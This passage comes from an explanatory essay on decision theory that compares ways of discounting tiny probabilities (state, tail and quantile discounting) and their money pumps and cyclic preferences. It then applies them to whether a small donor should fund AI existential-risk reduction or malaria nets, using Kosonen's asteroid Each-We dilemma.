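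She also has to choose a baseline for measuring gains and losses. If she uses a fixed zero point for utility, her other possessions can change her choice. Suppose she can either receive $1 or take a gamble with a 99% chance of gaining $10 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000. With a threshold of 0.02 and no money in the bank, she ignores the possible loss and takes the gamble. If she has $2,000 in the bank, the loss would still leave her above zero, so she counts it and takes the $1. Measuring from the status quo avoids this, but Kosonen notes that it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

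Tail Discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulated, ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends of the range. It works well in the case where a dart yields a different utility at every point it could hit, because the chooser can still ignore the best 1% and the worst 1% and evaluate the rest.

Both views violate Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. If X is better than Y, Independence requires that a 2% chance of X be better than a 2% chance of Y, if the remaining 98% has the same outcome in both cases. Suppose X gives nothing for certain, and Y is a coin flip that either wins $1 or loses $1 million. X is clearly better. Now compare two gambles, one with a 2% chance of X and the other with a 2% chance of Y, each with a 98% chance of $1 otherwise. The gamble with Y gives a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. With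 a threshold of 0.02, a stochastic discounter ignores the loss and values this gamble at 0.99. She values the gamble with X at 0.98, so she prefers the gamble with Y, however large the loss is.

This exposes her to another money pump. Suppose she holds the package with Y and knows that, if the 2% chance comes up, she will be able to give up the coin flip and get nothing instead. She would do so, which means her package is really the one with X. She will therefore pay half a cent now to remove that option, although she could have had the same package for free by not using it. She could instead resolve in advance never to give up the coin flip. But she would then have to take an even chance of losing $1 million when she could walk away, which Kosonen thinks no reasonable view would recommend.

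A pairwise state discounter gets this case right. She ignores both results of the coin flip, and the tie-break favours the package with X. But she violates Independence elsewhere. With the same threshold, she prefers a certain $1 to a 1% chance of $1,000. If she has only a 1% chance of receiving whichever option she chooses, she ignores every state in which the options differ, and the tie-break makes her prefer the gamble for $1,000. Kosonen argues in her later article that violating Independence exposes discounters in general to money pumps. Expected utility maximisers whose utilities have no upper limit also face money pumps in cases with infinitely many outcomes.

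### Fanaticism or circles

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if she accepts a 0.1% reduction in the chance that the ticket works, and he keeps repeating the offer. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. The series of trades seems disastrous even though each one looks like an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must allow someone to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, recommend giving up any certain good for a minute chance of something vast, or reject the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

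A tail discounter with a threshold of 1% accepts 4,602 trades and refuses the next, even though it would again multiply the years by ten and would lower her chance by only about 0.001 percentage points. Now suppose each trade adds a separate 1 in 1,000 risk that the ticket fails. A pairwise state discounter with the same threshold accepts all 50,000 trades if she considers each by itself, because the state in which only the old ticket would have worked is always negligible. Once the chance that either ticket works is also negligible, the tickets tie and the tie-break favours the new one. Yet if someone offered her a direct choice between the first ticket and the last, she would choose the first. A lower threshold wouldn't prevent this, because the devil could add the risk in smaller steps.

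Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that discounters cannot avoid this kind of trouble. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes, so a discounter needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to keep. Cibinel claims that any such procedure leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those of orthodox theory or to circular preferences. Cibinel applies this argument to Tail Discounting, among other views, and argues that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

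A discounter who changes the rule to avoid paying Pascal's mugger can end up with cyclic preferences. Pascal's 5% chance of an equally good afterlife, which led an outcome discounter to pay the mugger, would also lead a tail discounter with a 3% threshold to pay. The tail discounter could avoid this by applying the threshold to the differences between paying and not paying. But someone who compared the devil's tickets that way would again accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last.

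Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* extends the problem beyond discounting. He argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism while accepting acyclicity, a minimal dominance principle and the claim that every outcome could be better or worse. His middle view permits people to have no settled preference between a safe option and a long shot.

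## Does it give a reason not to prioritise AI existential risk?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example by killing everyone. Longtermists, who think we should be especially concerned with how the far future goes, often argue for trying to prevent AI from causing one. So many people could live in the future that even a tiny reduction in the risk may do more good in expectation than anything else a person could do. Critics who call this argument Pascalian can say that an AI catastrophe is too improbable to worry about, or they can accept that it is fairly likely but say that one person's chance of preventing it is too small to count. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, calls these objections the Low Risks Argument and the No Difference Argument, and argues that neither undermines longtermism.

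Most estimates of the risk are far too high for the Low Risks Argument to apply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome like human extinction, or 10% on one version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how those questions were framed. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause, though people who think the risk is small are less likely to join the field. But even a risk of 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold. A discounter could get below the threshold by treating a catastrophe in each hour of the century as a separate possibility, but the same method would let her ignore any risk, however high.

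In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls the No Difference Argument the strongest objection of this kind. It doesn't require the risk to be low, but it does require ignoring improbable states rather than improbable outcomes. Tarsney points out that someone who works on existential risk slightly changes a probability that isn't itself small. As with the treatment that slightly raises a patient's chance of recovery, an outcome discounter would count the change, but a state discounter may ignore it.

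### A $10,000 donation

Kosonen's example is a donor with $10,000. If she buys malaria nets, she saves about 2.5 lives, at a little over $4,000 each. If she funds AI safety research, she lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next 100 years by 1 in 10 billion:

0.001 × 0.01 × ($10,000 / $1 billion) = 10⁻¹⁰.

The first two numbers come from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would eliminate at least 1% of that risk. They intended both figures to be conservative and acknowledged that there was no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. The last factor is based on the assumption that a small donation achieves a proportional share of what $1 billion would.

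On these figures, AI safety does more good in expectation if a catastrophe would prevent more than 25 billion future lives. A population of 11 billion with 80-year lifespans would reach that total in about 182 years. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) assumes 100 trillion future people and values a similar donation of £10,000 at 10,000 lives, compared with about four for the best short-term charities.

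A state discounter divides the possibilities by whether the donation would prevent a catastrophe.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | about 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.999 |
| AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Malaria nets | Catastrophe, 2.5 lives saved | Catastrophe, 2.5 lives saved | No catastrophe, 2.5 lives saved |

State 2 is the difference-making state, in which the donor's choice determines whether the catastrophe happens. If her threshold is above 1 in 10 billion, she ignores that state. In both other states, the nets save 2.5 lives and the donation to AI safety changes nothing, so she buys the nets, however many future people are at stake.

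The Pairwise and Set-Dependent versions work this way when these are the only two options. The Baseline version compares each donation with doing nothing. Without state 2, funding AI safety is no better than doing nothing, except as a tie-break, while the nets still save 2.5 lives. But the nets win only if the donor scores each donation by how much it improves on doing nothing. If she uses plain expected utilities, as in Kosonen's other examples of this version, AI safety can still win. She ignores state 2 when scoring AI safety but not when scoring the nets, because the nets don't affect whether there is a catastrophe. The nets' score therefore includes a 10⁻¹⁰ probability of catastrophe that the AI safety score leaves out, and with enough future people the expected loss outweighs the 2.5 lives saved.

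The table also assumes that the donation can't cause a catastrophe. Tarsney suggests in a footnote that history may be so sensitive to small changes that every choice has a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing one. Suppose the donation has a 2% chance of preventing one and a very slightly smaller chance of causing one. Neither state is negligible on any proposed threshold, so the donor has to count both, and the tiny difference between their probabilities can decide what she should do. State discounting doesn't include a rule for treating such unforeseeable effects as cancelling out.

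### Why these three states?

The table groups all AI catastrophes together, regardless of how they happen or how bad they are, and Kosonen considers this arbitrary. If the donor divides states by utility, catastrophes of different value belong to different states. This splits a small chance of preventing a catastrophe into even less probable states, but it can also split a large chance into states improbable enough to ignore. Suppose a government could cut the risk by ten percentage points, spread equally over 2,000 possible catastrophes of different value. Each state in which it prevents one has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so with Buffon's threshold the government would ignore all of them, even though the No Difference Argument should apply only to people who are unlikely to make a difference. Dividing by utility also brings back violations of dominance, which Kosonen illustrates with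 two space settlement programmes.

Even if the donor groups catastrophes together, her choice on the Set-Dependent version can depend on which other charities are available. Kosonen imagines a 5% risk of catastrophe and a threshold of 2%. Donating to an AI safety charity would lower the risk to 3%. The state in which this donation makes the difference has a probability of 2%, which meets the threshold, so the donor prefers this charity to the nets. Suppose she can also give to a mixed charity that would save one life and lower the risk to 4%. There are now two difference-making states, one in which either AI donation would prevent the catastrophe and one in which only the first would. Each has a probability of 1%, so she ignores both and buys the nets. A pairwise discounter has cyclic preferences among the same three donations.

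Someone could make the No Difference Argument without dividing up states. Tarsney describes a rule, Quantile Discounting, that orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the options percentile by percentile. If one option is better almost everywhere, the rule favours it, however much worse it is in the rest of the range. The nets lead to a better outcome than AI safety in all but one ten-billionth of the range, so the rule favours the nets. This captures the thought behind the argument more reliably than state discounting, because the result doesn't depend on how many kinds of catastrophe there are.

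Quantile Discounting also produces circular preferences, but the circles can be very long. Tarsney estimates that someone who ignored differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ could avoid circles of fewer than 10¹⁵ steps, whereas state discounting can produce a circle with three charities. He still considers the circularity a serious problem. On his own middle view, a donor with no settled preference could keep choosing the sure improvement until her past choices commit her to doing otherwise.

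### Which thresholds exclude the donation?

The figures in the example are now old. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on the problem. Many people in the field now think it needs talent more than money, which would make an extra dollar less useful. But no one seems to have replaced the estimate of what $1 billion would achieve, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum essay responding to a 2025 book on longtermism, still relies on it. The following table keeps the assumption that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk and varies only the size of the risk.

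| Risk of catastrophe | Reduction from $10,000 | Reduction from $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 400 |

Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the effect of a $10,000 donation in every row, but Monton would not, because his threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. On the lowest estimate, he would have to take even a ten-cent donation into account. Someone with his threshold can therefore refuse to pay Pascal's mugger and still fund AI safety. But even he would ignore a $10,000 donation to asteroid detection, which Kosonen estimates would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 33 quadrillion.

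The argument is also much weaker when applied to large funders. With a 5% risk, $200 million would reach Buffon's threshold and about $14 million would reach Condorcet's. At most, then, the No Difference Argument gives ordinary donors, but not governments or large foundations, a reason to spend their money elsewhere.

A threshold high enough to exclude the ordinary donor is not obviously reasonable. Greaves and MacAskill note that people wear seatbelts even though driving 500 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. At that rate, 1 in 10 billion is the risk of driving about 90 yards, which anyone might ignore. But Condorcet's threshold would also exclude the risk of driving 500 miles. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discounting, replies that wearing a seatbelt is almost no trouble and that a driver should consider her lifetime risk, which is about 1 in 100,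 rather than the risk of each trip. If a discounter adds up small risks across her own trips, one might ask why she shouldn't also add up small chances of doing good across many donors.

### The asteroid

Kosonen's main reply to the No Difference Argument raises this question with an example. An asteroid is heading for Earth and will almost certainly hit unless someone stops it. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that there are 5,000 defence teams, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success. If they all try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

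1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Trying has a small downside, and every team ignores states with a probability below 1%. A team has a 0.1% chance of making the difference if no one else tries, but only about 7 in a million if everyone else does, because another team will probably succeed anyway. In both cases the team ignores the state in which it makes the difference and considers only the downside of trying, so no one tries and the asteroid hits.

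A team that maximized expected utility would try to reduce the risk. With eight billion lives at stake, a 7 in a million chance of saving them is worth more than 50,000 lives in expectation. People often justify voting in the same way, by multiplying the tiny chance of deciding an election by the number of people it affects. Discounters can't use this justification when the chance is below their threshold.

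Derek Parfit called such cases Each-We Dilemmas. Each person does better by a theory's standards, but together they do worse by those same standards. Unlike the participants in a prisoner's dilemma, who have competing interests, the teams here all want to save the planet and accept the same theory of how to choose.

Kosonen concludes that the No Difference Argument fails whichever of two options discounters choose. They can take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference, a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. The asteroid teams would then try, but the donor would also have to count her contribution to AI safety, because all the donors together have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe. If discounters instead refuse to consider the group, their theory leads to disaster and is hard to believe.

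### Counting what the group can do

Whether counting the group restores the case for AI safety depends on how much the money reduces the risk and which threshold the discounter uses. On the original estimate, $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but only a tenth of Buffon's. With a 5% risk, the reduction is 1 in 2,000, and a discounter using either threshold would have to count it. A discounter with Buffon's threshold could therefore accept Collective Difference-Making and still ignore AI safety only if she thought the risk was far lower than most surveyed researchers do or that the money would achieve much less.

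Pooling also does little if everyone's success depends on the same unlikely condition. Suppose all 5,000 defences use one untested guidance system that has a 0.1% chance of working. They would succeed or fail together, so the group's chance would be no better than a single team's. Kosonen makes the same point about Pascal's mugger, who either has magical powers or doesn't, however many people pay him. Efforts to make AI safe are presumably somewhere in between, because many of them rely on the same ideas and organisations. A donor who thought such work could help only if some one-in-a-million condition held would gain nothing from pooling, but that view is much more pessimistic than the assumption that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred.

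A chooser might have several reasons to consider the group. Alexander Dietz argues that groups can have reasons to make things better, which may give each member a reason to do her part. Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as it is still uncertain whether enough people will act. Kosonen isn't sure that Nefsky would apply this to the asteroid case, where each team could succeed alone. Rule-consequentialists would follow the rule whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, and a rule of trying to stop asteroids would presumably qualify.

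Evidential decision theory gives a different reason. It evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one does it, including outcomes the act doesn't cause. If the teams all reason alike, one team's decision to try is evidence that the others will try too, and that the asteroid will probably miss. This reason doesn't apply to a donor whose choice is little evidence of what other donors will do.

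It is also hard to say who belongs to the group. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* asks whether it includes the people creating the problem, which for AI would mean the developers. The author tentatively suggests counting everyone who takes the same action, but admits this is underspecified. The essay would count a $10 donation to AI safety because it belongs to a larger effort, but would ignore an independent researcher whose work reduced the risk by 1 in 10²⁰. It isn't clear why the researcher doesn't belong to the larger effort too.

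If the group is too small, the original problem returns. Kosonen imagines asteroids heading for many planets, each of which has one defence that is unlikely to work. With 5,000 planets and a 0.1% chance for each, about five would survive if they all used their defences. If the people on each planet consider only their own planet, nobody tries and probably no planet survives. If they count the others, whether they should try depends on how many distant planets face the same choice, even though the planets can't affect one another. They may also have no idea how many others there are. And if a chooser counts everyone in a large enough universe, she may hardly ever ignore a small probability, and so act in practice like an expected utility maximizer.

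### Accepting the collective failure

A discounter could instead accept that the asteroid hits. Each team can choose only whether to make its own attempt, and the 99.3% chance depends on a plan that no single team can carry out. On this view, we shouldn't judge a rule for individual choice by what would happen if everyone followed it, because no one gets to choose for everyone. The commenter who asked who belongs to the group makes a similar distinction between seatbelts and AI. A driver who talks herself out of wearing a seatbelt today may use the same reasoning on every later trip, so she has reason to consider all the trips together. But a typical donor has hardly any influence over what other donors do.

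The discussion below the essay includes a harder case for this reply. Eight billion people must each choose between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million chance of an awful, painful experience. They all ignore probabilities below a threshold slightly above one in a million, so they all take the chance, and about 8,000 of them suffer. Everyone agrees that this is worse than eight billion trivial inconveniences, but no one can tell anyone else that they should have chosen differently. The essay's author is willing to say that everyone chose rationally and the 8,000 were unlucky, but is much more inclined to add up the risks if each person could accept the inconvenience to protect someone else. The asteroid teams and donors to AI safety are mostly trying to protect other people, so the collective failure is harder to accept in their case.

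Rejecting state discounting would not by itself show that the donor should fund AI safety. She could still doubt the estimate of what her money would achieve, or have no settled preference between the two donations, as Tarsney allows.
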